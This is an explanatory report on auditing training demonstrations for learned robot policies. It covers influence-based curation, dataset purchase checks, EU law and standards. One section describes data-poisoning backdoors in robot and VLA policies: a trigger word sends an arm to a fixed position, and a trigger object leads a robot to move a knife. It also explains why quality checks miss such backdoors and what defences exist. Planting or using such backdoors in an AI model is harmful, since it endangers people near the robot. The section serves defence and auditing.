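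Here $(s,a)$ is a state and action from a demonstration, $(s',a')$ is a state and action from a rollout, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The first gradient, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$, is the direction of parameter change that makes the rollout action more likely. The second, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$, is the direction that increases the training loss on the demonstrated action. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises as the parameters change. In directions where it rises sharply, one demonstration can't move the parameters far, because that would raise the loss on the others too much.

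Step 4 combines these values into a score for demonstration $\xi$:

$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th rollout and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. Removing it from a dataset of $n$ demonstrations should change the average return by about $-\hat\Psi(\xi)/n$.

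### A case with three demonstrations

Suppose a policy has only one parameter, $\theta$, the height above a dish rack at which the arm aims to release a plate. The actual release height varies around $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. In the three demonstrations, the arm releases the plate at 1, 2 and 6 centimetres. Training with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$, where $a$ is a demonstrated release height, sets $\theta$ to the average of the three heights, 3 centimetres. In one of two rollouts, the arm releases the plate at 2 centimetres and the plate lands safely. In the other, the arm releases it at 4 centimetres and the plate breaks.

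The gradient for each rollout is its release height minus 3, which gives −1 and +1. The gradient for each demonstration is 3 minus its release height, which gives 2, 1 and −3. $H$ and $T$ are both 1.

| Demonstration | Influence on the safe release | Influence on the failed release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 2 cm | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 cm | −3 | +3 | −3 |

The auditor would remove the 6-centimetre demonstration. Retraining on the other two lowers the release height to 1.5 centimetres. The influence estimate would have predicted 2 centimetres, because it scales up the effect of a small change in weight to approximate a full deletion. It also predicts that the average return will rise from 0 to 1, which would mean success on every run. Two rollouts are too few to justify that prediction, so the scores are better for ranking demonstrations than for predicting success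 rates.

The three scores add up to zero. Exact scores must do this if training has reached the minimum of the loss, because the demonstrations' gradients then cancel out. Unless every score is zero, at least one demonstration will therefore have a negative score, even in a flawless dataset. A low rank is a reason to watch an episode, but it doesn't prove that the episode is faulty.

Real policies need further approximations. The Hessian of a network with millions of parameters is too large to invert, so Agia and colleagues used a method called TRAK, which compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. A diffusion policy also has no simple formula for the probability of an action. When they substituted the policy's training loss, the demonstrations identified as influential rarely resembled the rollouts. They switched to the average squared size of the network's noise prediction, which had worked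 better in earlier research on image generators.

CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, which ignores interactions between them. For example, deleting one of two nearly identical demonstrations may change little, even when deleting both would change a lot. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such interactions can reduce the benefit when many demonstrations are involved.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

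Agia and colleagues first tested CUPID on three simulated tasks from robomimic, each with 300 demonstrations from operators of varying skill. They used 100 rollouts to score the demonstrations and 500 to evaluate each resulting policy.

The most striking result was on Transport, the two-armed task, where a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations outperformed the published diffusion policy with less than a tenth of its parameters. However, that selection used a variant called CUPID-QUALITY, which gives equal weight to the influence score and to a second score that penalizes demonstrations with extreme influence values. About 15 per cent of the data was enough for Lift, the easiest task, but on the nut task removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

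DemInf, the mutual-information method, selected more demonstrations labeled high quality in robomimic than CUPID did. Policies trained on CUPID's selections still matched or beat those trained on DemInf's, so an auditor shouldn't use the operator's skill as a proxy for a demonstration's effect on the robot's policy.

The team then used a real Franka arm, with 25 rollouts for scoring and 25 for testing on each of three tasks. In the first task, the arm tied a rope in a figure of eight around a cleat. The 160 demonstrations had four levels of quality, and the lower levels included uneven progress, retries and recoveries. CUPID improved the success rate by 38 per cent, averaged over removing old demonstrations and adding new ones, and CUPID-QUALITY improved it more.

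In the second task, the arm had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations slid the bin, and 40 picked it up and repositioned it first. For the rollouts, the researchers secretly changed how weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. CUPID ranked the sliding demonstrations low because they had made the failed actions more likely, and the retrained policies succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time. DemInf and CUPID-QUALITY left too many sliding demonstrations in the data because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and so looked worse.

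CUPID could find this weakness only because the rollouts used the altered bin. With the original bin, sliding would probably have worked, and CUPID would have attributed the successes to the sliding demonstrations.

The third task tested a shortcut. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone or vertically if another book lay on top.

| Scene | Background | Correct movement | Demonstrations |
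|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

The two movements are equally common, so a count of movements would show a balanced dataset. But a policy that used only the background would choose the correct movement in 100 of the 120 demonstrations. In tests with a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. Its success rate was 44 per cent, which rose to 84 per cent after CUPID removed half of the data, including many horizontal pulls in front of the white background. With 25 trials for each policy, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is about 13 to 60 percentage points.

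Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on the rope and bin datasets that CUPID had curated with the smaller diffusion policies. π0 couldn't complete either task reliably when fine-tuned on the full datasets, but it did much better with the curated data. Its general pretraining had therefore not made it robust to poor demonstrations. The result suggests that a developer could audit data with a small policy before training a large one. The same demonstration can influence two models differently, so this should work best for faults that would harm any policy, such as a brittle way of moving the bin.

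The number of rollouts needed depends on the task. In simulation, CUPID's selections stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and the nut task, and after 50 to 100 on Transport. CUPID measured this by the skill labels of the selected demonstrations rather than by training new policies at each number of rollouts. Its own results show that skill labels don't reliably predict success, so these figures are only a rough guide. Calculating the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy.

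### Demo-SCORE and DataMIL

Demo-SCORE, from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), also uses rollouts but doesn't trace the policy's parameters. It runs copies of the policy saved at several points in training, then trains a small classifier to predict from the robot's state at one moment whether the run will succeed. The classifier scores every moment of each demonstration, and Demo-SCORE removes demonstrations whose average score falls below a threshold. It tests the classifier on rollouts from the last copy to check that the classifier hasn't just memorized one copy's habits.

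On a simulated nut task with six mixtures of demonstrations, filtering raised average success from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent. Success was still 92.0 per cent with only 10 rollouts from each copy used for training and 50 for the final check. On four tasks with ALOHA, a real two-armed robot, filtering raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points. All the demonstrations the filter removed had succeeded. For instance, it tended to remove those in which the operator picked up a marker by the edge of its cap, a grasp that people could do reliably but the policy could not.

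Demo-SCORE assumes that the states in failed rollouts resemble those in unreliable demonstrations. The assumption fails in the book task, where most failures would involve a stacked book. Demo-SCORE then attributes the failures to the stacked book instead of the misleading background, and removing the demonstrations with a stacked book would strengthen the policy's reliance on that background. It also can't learn from the bin task, because every rollout failed.

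Agia and colleagues found Demo-SCORE much weaker than CUPID, but their comparison on the real arm put Demo-SCORE at a disadvantage. To stay within 25 rollouts, they used a single copy of the policy, so they couldn't check Demo-SCORE's classifier against another copy. Chen and colleagues found that omitting this check lowered average success on the nut task from 94.4 to 88.5 per cent.

DataMIL addresses a different problem, choosing data for a new task from a large existing collection. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, predict how well a policy would perform if it trained on a subset $D'$ by adding up a score $\tau$ for each item $z$ in it:

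$$\hat f(D')=\sum_{z\in D'}\tau(z)$$

For small policies, each training item's score comes from training 10,000 policies on random tenths of the data and using regression to estimate how much the item helps. For larger networks, the score comes from calculating how small changes in the item's weight near the end of training would alter the result.

DataMIL needs no rollouts because it measures performance by how well the policy predicts the actions in a few demonstrations of the new task. In four simulated tasks, selecting data this way gave only slightly lower success rates than selecting it by rollout outcomes. But like any test on recordings, this measure is a weak guide to failures that begin when the policy drifts off course.

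On ten LIBERO tasks, policies trained on the data DataMIL selected had an average success rate of 37.8 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for policies trained on all the data and 36.4 per cent for the best similarity-based method. DataMIL ranked first on only two of the ten tasks. The gain was larger in four real-robot tests that drew on Open X-Embodiment, where DataMIL averaged 61.0 per cent and the next best method averaged 40.0 per cent. Each of those results comes from one training run and between 14 and 39 trials.

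The table compares what the three methods need.

| | CUPID | Demo-SCORE | DataMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove or add demonstrations | Remove demonstrations | Select data for a new task |
| Rollouts for scoring | 100 simulated or 25 real | 80–400 simulated or 100–125 real | None |
| Other requirement | Access to the policy's gradients | Both successes and failures | 5–40 demonstrations of the new task |
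| Main assumption | Gradients predict the effect of retraining | Bad demonstrations resemble failed rollouts | Better predictions mean better behaviour |
| Extra computing | About one policy training run | A small classifier | Often 3–5 times a normal training run |

CUPID best suits an auditor investigating a particular policy's known failures, because it links those failures to the demonstrations behind them. Demo-SCORE is simpler if the robot succeeds at least sometimes and the auditor can't access the policy's gradients. DataMIL is useful when physical trials are expensive or dangerous, but scoring 300,000 trajectories took three to four days on four data-centre processors. Among newer papers, *ATHENA* (2026) aims to speed up influence calculations for datasets with many tasks, and *TUCO* (2026) aims to choose simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones.

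None of these methods explains why a demonstration is harmful. Dass and colleagues found that their highest- and lowest-ranked examples often looked alike and came from the same robot or dataset. An auditor should therefore compare the actions as well as the images, and look for something the low-ranked episodes share, such as an operator, a grasp or a background.

### Testing whether the pruning is worthwhile

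An attribution method can beat random deletion and still be a poor choice if counting frames works better. *Auditing Offline Demonstration Pruning for Online Robot Deployment*, presented at ICML 2026, sets out four tests, or gates, for any method that deletes demonstrations.

The first check is a paired comparison with random pruning of the same amount of data. In the case study, the researchers pruned robomimic's can-moving dataset with a version of TRAK that scores whole demonstrations. Over ten pairs of policies and 300 rollouts per method, TRAK pruning beat random pruning by 4.7 percentage points and did better in nine of the ten pairs. The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 9.1 points, so the advantage is probably real but may be tiny.

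Next, the developer compares the method with alternatives that need less compute. TracIn, a simpler attribution method that doesn't use the Hessian, did as well as TRAK. Pruning by episode length did better than both, even though it doesn't require a trained policy.

The held-out stress test repeats the comparison on data not used to develop the method. The case study used another dataset of mixed quality, and pruning by length again beat both TRAK and random pruning. For the dish-rack robot, this data could be demonstrations from kitchens and operators that the developer hasn't used before.

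Finally, a mechanism check means looking at what the method removed to see why it worked. The length rule deleted 270 episodes from the mixed dataset, and 260 of them came from the less skilled operators. The rule worked because robomimic's less skilled operators take longer. It would fail where long episodes are mostly waits or recoveries.

The case study doesn't show that selecting demonstrations by length would beat CUPID, which is a different attribution method that uses the outcomes of rollouts. Agia and colleagues don't report a comparison with length. Length might explain some of CUPID's gain on the rope task, where poor demonstrations included retries. On the bin task, selecting by length would probably have favored the wrong demonstrations, since lifting and repositioning the bin takes an extra step and presumably makes those demonstrations longer.

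### What the rollouts don't show

An auditor can trace only failures that occur during the rollouts. If nobody reaches towards the rack during them, the influence scores won't identify which demonstrations would make the arm hit a hand.

Rare hazards are likely to be missing from the rollouts. If the arm would strike someone in one rollout out of 200, the chance that 25 rollouts include no collision is about 88 per cent, and with 100 rollouts it is still 61 per cent. The auditor would need about 600 rollouts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one collision, and one would hardly be enough to identify its causes. Staging the situations in the hazard list, with a dummy hand in place of a real one, and using those runs for scoring is more efficient.

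A hazardous run can also count as a success. If the robot has a near miss but the plate still reaches the rack, the run gets a return of +1, and the demonstrations that taught that path gain influence. The auditor could instead assign −1 to every run that breaks a distance or force limit. CUPID's formula allows this, but Agia and colleagues tested only returns based on task completion.

Some failures cannot be traced to particular demonstrations. If the policy drops glasses because no demonstration contains a glass, CUPID will still rank some demonstrations lowest, even though none of them caused the failure. The same applies when the fault is in the robot. In Maniformer's test of a miscalibrated robot, all 30 trials failed although the training data were clean, and an auditor who deleted the lowest-ranked demonstrations would have thrown away good data. A ranking also cannot reveal a fault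 that every demonstration shares.

Influence methods belong after the checks on coverage, calibration and labels, when some failures are still unexplained. Agia's (2026) dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents CUPID together with monitors that detect failures while a robot is running.

### Could cautious demonstrations be removed?

Ranking demonstrations by task success could remove some of the most careful ones. Suppose a tester counts a run as failed if the arm doesn't put the plate in the rack within 30 seconds. Someone keeps a hand near the rack for 20 seconds, and the arm waits, as its demonstrations taught it to, and runs out of time. The run gets −1, so the demonstrations that made waiting more likely rank lower. If the arm had hurried past the hand and finished on time, the demonstrations behind that movement would have ranked higher.

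The concern that curation could make a policy less careful around people is inferred from the way the scores work. The experiments with CUPID, Demo-SCORE and DataMIL measured task success and didn't test for this effect, but their findings make it plausible. In the rope task, CUPID favoured steady demonstrations over those with retries and recoveries. This raised the success rate, but the team didn't test whether the new policy was worse at recovering from mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Demo-SCORE can narrow the range of states a policy can handle, and they recommend it only for the last stage of training.

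If testers count a safe wait as a success and allow enough time for it, CUPID should rate demonstrations of waiting as helpful. DataMIL may also keep them if the demonstrations of the new task include waits. Dass and colleagues improved DataMIL's selections on LIBERO by doubling the weight of the moments just before a grasp. A developer could do the same for moments when a person's hand is near, though this too is untested.

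Before deleting any of the low-ranked episodes, the developer should count how many are tagged for a nearby person, a wait or a recovery, and have someone watch those episodes. They can then train one policy with them and another without, and test both in staged trials with a dummy hand. If only the policy trained with these episodes meets the dish-rack arm's requirement to hold still near a hand, the developer should keep them, even if the other policy loads more plates.

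## Provenance, tampering and documentation

A developer who buys or downloads demonstrations can't ask the operator to record an episode again, and often doesn't know who the operator was. Checks on files, labels and coverage still work on such data, but a seller may have a reason to hide faults, and someone may have altered the files before the developer received them. So the auditor also needs the data's provenance, a record of where each episode came from and what people have done to it since.

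### How much of the data is usable

A company reportedly bought a million hours of training data and could use only 10 to 20 per cent of it. Yao Maoqing, the chairman of Maniformer, confirmed the story, according to *机器人低质数据泛滥* (彭, 2026), an article from the business news service Yicai that doesn't name the buyer or the seller. Maniformer sells competing data, so Yao benefits if buyers grow wary of cheap offers. He complained that many collectors record whatever suits their own sites and equipment before finding out what robot makers need, and that some sellers later resell the same data at a lower price.

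Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* reports that Objectways, an annotation company that pays people to film themselves working, finds about half of the submitted footage usable. The figure comes from the company's founder, Ravi Rajalingam. He sells robot training data, and a high rejection rate makes his company look selective.

The two figures come from different stages. Rajalingam was referring to footage that contractors submit to his company, whereas the buyer in Yao's story found the waste after paying. The articles also don't define "usable", and footage that one developer discards as repetitive may suit another.

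Data collected without a robot can lose its price advantage if much of it is unusable. DoNews' *从“采得多”到“用得上”* gives prices of 100 to 300 yuan an hour for this data and 300 to 1,000 yuan an hour for data from real robots. If only 10 to 20 per cent of the cheaper data is usable, it costs between 500 and 3,000 yuan per usable hour.

Robot makers interviewed for Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) also described suppliers' data as inconsistent, and one chief executive said that collection centres lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Several robot companies now collect their own data, which gives them a reason to criticize outside suppliers. Some also sell it, including the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside clients.

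*具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), by the Chinese government research institute CAICT and two partners, finds that collection centres duplicate one another's tasks, produce less than planned and lack variety. CAICT led the drafting of a Chinese standard for dataset quality, so it has an interest in showing that the market needs one.

### Checks before accepting a dataset

The buyer and seller should define "usable" in the contract. 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a Beijing government list of datasets in demand, contains some possible terms. One entry specifies 99 per cent label accuracy and clear, steady video with faces and private areas masked. Another specifies complete timestamps, images and task labels.

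The buyer and seller also need to agree on how to test an accuracy figure such as 99 per cent. If the rule allows no errors in 300 episodes, a seller who delivers exactly 99 per cent accuracy will fail about 95 per cent of the time. A fairer rule is to review 1,000 episodes and allow up to 15 errors. A delivery with 1 per cent errors then passes about 95 per cent of the time, and one with 2 per cent errors passes about 15 per cent of the time.

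| What to establish | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Origin and rights | Ask for each episode's site, date, device and operator code, and for the consent of anyone filmed. Contact some of the sites. |
| Location | Compare the stated country and type of building with what the video shows. |
| Originality | Compare the delivery with public datasets and with data already in hand. |
| Meaning of the numbers | Get the calibration files, the units and the control mode, and find out whether actions are commanded or measured. |
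| Processing | Get the raw files for a random sample and repeat the seller's processing. |
| Coverage | Count the episodes that pass every other check in each cell of the coverage grid. |
| Benefit | Train one policy with a trial batch and another with the same amount of the developer's own data. |

A dishonest seller could profit by mislabelling the country where footage was recorded. Rajalingam said that some customers pay extra for footage from homes in the United States, where wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam. To find resold data, software can first look for identical files. Re-encoding a video changes the file, so the software should also compare joint readings or image features.

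The buyer should run all these checks on a small trial batch before ordering the rest. They should also repeat the random sample on every later delivery, because a good trial batch shows only that the seller can produce good data, not that later deliveries will be as good.

Auditors of public datasets often have nobody to ask about the data. Zhou, Modak and colleagues (2025), in *Curate, Connect, Inquire*, found no shared standard for describing robot datasets. Their search for "Human Robot Interaction" in the research archive Zenodo returned 70 datasets, and they note that most datasets lack basic information such as the collection method. They designed a report template that has fields for the robot model, sensors, experimental method, later processing and a statement of the quality checks done before release. The dataset's makers write that statement themselves, so an auditor should treat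 it as a list of claims to test.

### Who could tamper with the data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make a model misbehave. Much of the research on poisoning robot policies concerns backdoors, which are shortcuts planted on purpose. A policy with a backdoor works normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain word, object or starting pose, and then misbehaves as the attacker trained it to.

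An attacker may not need to know much about the model. *State Backdoor* (2026) considers an attacker who can change the fine-tuning data but doesn't know the model's design, its parameters or how the developer trains it. A contributor to a public collection, a contractor filming at home, a labelling company or an employee who can edit the stored files could have that kind of access. Someone could also publish an altered copy of a popular dataset under a similar name.

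Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, measured what one malicious contributor could do. They fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open VLA, to place a Lego brick on a black square with a low-cost arm. The training data had 320 clean episodes and zero, one or three poisoned ones. They tested each policy on the real arm in 30 trials with normal instructions and 90 with a trigger word added.

| Poisoned episodes | Success, normal instruction | Success, with trigger word |
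|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, less than 1 per cent of the data, the trigger word made the arm move to a fixed position and stay there. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task.

The unfamiliar word also impaired the clean policy, so the effect of a single poisoned episode is the drop from 27.8 to 6.7 per cent, not from 50. That drop is too large to be chance variation between trials, though each policy came from only one training run. The evidence that normal behaviour stayed the same is weaker, because with 30 trials per policy, a change of up to about 25 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The study also covers only one task, one model and one trigger word.

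Making a robot carry out a chosen sequence of movements is harder than making it fail, because the attacker has to control many steps precisely. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, presents a backdoor designed to do this, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) claims sustained control with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. *TMT* (2026) shows a real robot told to put a carrot in a pot. When the trigger, an eggplant, was on the table, the robot instead picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. This example shows that a backdoor can create a physical hazard, but not how reliably.

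### Why quality checks can miss it

Most quality checks are designed to catch accidental errors, so they can miss an episode that someone has poisoned carefully. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the altered movements stay within what the robot can physically do, so a check for impossible joint angles or sudden jumps would probably miss them.

Testing the trained policy doesn't help if the trigger never appears in the tests. Influence methods have the same limitation.

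Prediction error can fail to reveal a backdoor even when the tester knows the trigger. Bühler and Schutera measured how far each policy's predicted joint angles were from those in 80 held-out recordings. For the policy trained with one poisoned episode, adding the trigger word barely changed the average error, although success on the real arm fell to 6.7 per cent.

A random sample of videos is more likely to catch the attack if the number of poisoned episodes an attacker needs grows with the dataset. The community collection on LeRobot, an open robotics platform, has about 22,900 episodes, according to Bühler and Schutera. If an attacker had to poison 1 per cent of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one poisoned episode about 95 per cent of the time. If three were still enough, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which about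 250 poisoned documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, but leave open whether a small fixed number is also enough for large robot datasets.

### Defences and the evidence for them

A source record shows who recorded an episode, when, on which robot and with what software, and lists every later edit. If a contributor turns out to be malicious, the developer can remove all of that person's episodes and retrain. Bühler and Schutera argue that provenance should be a first-class concern, but they didn't test whether such records would have stopped their attack. A dishonest contributor can also falsify a record, so the auditor should compare some entries with evidence the contributor doesn't control, such as the server's upload times.

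A file hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A matching hash is therefore strong evidence that the file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but it doesn't show whether the contents were genuine to begin with. Hashing each file separately also doesn't reveal added files. Bühler and Schutera added poisoned episodes and left the clean ones unchanged, so every original file would still have matched. The developer should keep a digitally signed list of all the files and their hashes, stored where people who can edit the data can't edit the list. Such a list would also have revealed the episodes missing from DROID's public copy.

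Access control limits who can add, change or delete recordings. A developer can store the raw files so that nobody can overwrite them, require a second person to approve each change, and log who made it. These are ordinary security measures, supported by general experience with computer systems rather than by trials with robot data. They don't stop an attacker who is allowed to contribute recordings.

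Anomaly checks flag episodes that differ from the rest of the dataset. Software can list every word that appears in only a few instructions. A reviewer can read this list in minutes, and it would probably have exposed the odd trigger word in Bühler and Schutera's data. It would miss a trigger that is an everyday word or isn't a word at all. Software can also compare each contributor's episodes with other people's recordings of the same task, but how well this works is unknown. Bühler and Schutera leave anomaly detection to future work, and they say it is an open question how many poisoned episodes an auditor could detect.

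In a trigger test, the developer runs the trained policy with unusual words, objects and starting poses. A drop in success does not prove poisoning, since even a clean policy did worse with an unusual word. A stronger sign of poisoning is the robot doing the same unrelated thing every time, such as going to one fixed position. Passing the test is only weak evidence of safety, because nobody can try every possible trigger.

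Other defences work while the robot is running. The industrial-arm study looks for parts of the image that attract the policy's attention but lie outside the task area, and edits them out before the policy acts. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) similarly removes parts that attract abnormal attention. *TMT* detects backdoors during operation and is meant to work on tasks the detector hasn't seen. Image-based defences can't remove a trigger word in the instruction. They could also be dangerous near people, because they might treat a hand that suddenly appears beside a dish rack as an unexpected object outside the task area and edit it out. Before using such a defence, the developer should check that it never removes a hand.

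### What an audit record should hold

An audit record should let another person repeat the audit and reach the same findings. Owotogbe and colleagues say an audit must state its scope and the limits of its conclusion, and note that the available evidence depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who saw only the finished files can't say much about how a supplier made them. After practitioners reviewed the paper's list of audit requirements, the researchers added one about outside components and suppliers.

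The following record is for the dish-rack arm, with invented figures.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset version | Version 3.1, 41,300 episodes; signed list of file hashes attached |
| Sources and access | 30,000 episodes recorded by the developer, 11,300 bought from one supplier; auditor had raw files only for the first group |
| Requirements | At least 20 episodes in each of 54 combinations with a hand in the way; wrong instructions in under 3% of episodes; camera lag under 20 milliseconds |
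| Sampling | 1,000 random episodes (random seed 4127) and all 1,190 with a hand in the way; 50 wrong instructions planted to test the reviewers |
| Tools and thresholds | Names, versions and settings of all software; every limit used |
| Findings | 12 wrong instructions in the random sample; reviewers caught 41 of the 50 planted ones; camera 90 milliseconds late in 212 episodes; 96 copies from a public dataset |
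| Changes | 12 instructions corrected, 212 episodes realigned, 96 removed; originals kept; result saved as version 3.2 with 41,204 episodes |
| Remaining defects | Probably about 600 wrong instructions; three combinations with gloved hands have only 11, 14 and 16 episodes; no children's hands |
| Decision | Suitable for training; robot not to work near gloved hands or children |
| Next audit | After any new data, relabelling, or change of camera or gripper |
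| Signed by | Name, date and job; an employee of the developer who did not collect or label the data |

The reviewers caught 82 per cent of the planted errors, so the 12 errors they found in 1,000 episodes suggest a true rate of about 1.5 per cent. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound is about 2.4 per cent, ignoring uncertainty in the reviewers' detection rate. The dataset therefore meets its 3 per cent limit but would have failed a 2 per cent limit. A later reader couldn't work this out from a record that gave only "12 errors found".

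The dataset fails the coverage requirement in three combinations, and the decision restricts the robot's use accordingly. If someone later removes more episodes to improve the success rate, a reader can compare the two versions and see whether any of these combinations has lost episodes. The signature makes a named person responsible for the decision, and the note about that person's job helps a reader judge how independent the audit was.

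### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, the most direct legal requirement for training data, requires the data for a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider's data practices must cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, possible biases, and gaps. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will work. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data from that setting (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Other parts of the Act require documentation of the data's origin and, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning.

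None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A product model already on sale by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The recital explaining this exemption doesn't say whether retraining a policy on new data counts as such a change.

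Article 10 also no longer applies directly to most robots, because the Omnibus moved machinery, which includes industrial and commercial robots, to a different part of the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023), and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data from corruption. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the data and the testing process. The regulation doesn't cover every household robot, because it excludes some domestic appliances that fall under other EU laws.

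The new data requirements will apply only to high-risk AI, and whether a robot policy is high-risk can depend on whether it has a safety function. For example, a policy might control an arm that loads dish racks in a restaurant. If a separate sensor and controller stop the arm when someone comes close, the policy only automates the loading, and under the Omnibus automation alone is not a safety function. If the maker relies on the policy to keep the arm still near a hand, the policy probably does have a safety function.

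Even then, it may not count as high-risk, because a machine's AI is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess it. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, this assessment is compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company that could gain work from a broad reading, points out that the regulation doesn't define this phrase. The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also cover policies that stop learning before sale, as most do.

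The EU rules come closest to an independent data audit for products that remain in the first part of the AI Act's list, such as medical devices. If a surgical robot's learned policy is high-risk, an outside assessor, called a notified body, examines the technical documentation and can access the training data where necessary. The law doesn't require the assessor to audit the whole dataset, and the Omnibus doesn't list this right of access among the provisions the Commission must carry over to machinery.

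### Standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In the EU, complying with one can create a legal presumption that a product meets the law, but only if the EU has officially listed the standard for that purpose.

ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series on data quality for machine learning. It covers terms, measures, management and governance, and a developer could use it to organize an audit of robot data. It doesn't specify limits for camera lag or how many episodes should show a hand. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety in more detail and treats datasets as something to specify, check and maintain, but it is for road vehicles.

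The main robot safety standards, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, cover hazards, protective stops, speed and force, but not training datasets. *Humanoid robot datasets*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists a project that began in January 2026 to develop a standard on general requirements for such datasets.

China already has several documents on this kind of data. 章 and 戚 (2026) announce GB/Z 218.1-2026, on the quality of data collected in the real world, in *标准赋能向新而行具身智能领域国家标准发布*. The document took effect on publication, and its GB/Z code marks it as non-binding national guidance. The announcement comes from an institute that helped write the document. A companion document, GB/Z 220-2026, covers platforms that generate data, according to 中金在线's *具身智能有了国家标准* (2026), an article that promotes a Huawei product.

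YD/T 6771-2026 sets quality requirements and evaluation methods for embodied-AI datasets. DoNews reports that more than 40 organizations drafted it under CAICT's lead and that it took effect on 1 November 2026. The "T" in its code marks it as a recommended standard. *具身智能领域首份行业标准发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the similarly numbered YD/T 6770-2026 covers benchmark tests of finished systems. A new national working group began preparing further data standards on 10 November.

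| Rule | Binding? | What it reaches | Separate independent data audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, from August 2028 for products | High-risk AI in products such as medical robots | No, but an assessor can get access to the data |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027; AI data rules by August 2028 | Industrial and commercial robots, some household ones | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No | Data for any machine learning | No |
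| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Road vehicles | No |
| ISO 10218, ISO 13482 | No | Industrial and personal care robots | No |
| GB/Z 218.1-2026 | No | Real-world data for embodied AI | No |
| YD/T 6771-2026 | No | Datasets for embodied AI | No |

A customer who wants an independent audit of a robot's training data has to ask for one in the contract. The contract should give the auditor access to the raw recordings and the supplier's source records, because an auditor who receives only the finished dataset can't check either.

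## Data quality compared with other ways to make robots reliable

A robot may keep breaking plates even though an audit finds nothing wrong with its training data. Even when the data is at fault, another remedy may cost less than fixing it. Developers can also collect more data, change the model or its training method, let the robot learn from corrections and its own runs, detect failures during operation, put safety limits outside the policy, or change the robot's mechanics and controller. Each remedy suits different faults, so an auditor who recommends cleaning the data should be able to explain why another remedy wouldn't do.

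### More data

Extra episodes help most when they show the robot something new. The scaling study described earlier found this for rooms and objects, and *π0.7* (2026), a paper on Physical Intelligence's VLA of the same name, found it for tasks. The researchers trained one version of the model on all their data, one without a random 20 per cent, and one without the 20 per cent with the most varied tasks. They then tested all three on short tasks for which they had deliberately collected no data. The version without the varied tasks did much worse than the other two, although it had as much data as the version with the random cut. The researchers warn that they can't be sure which skills are really new in a dataset this large.

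New data can fill gaps in coverage and reduce the effect of random errors, but it can't correct a fault that the new episodes share, such as a missing camera view, or fix a miscalibrated joint on the finished robot. The cost also rises with every hour collected, and at the prices DoNews gives for data from real robots, 1,000 hours cost between 300,000 and 1 million yuan.

### A different model or training method

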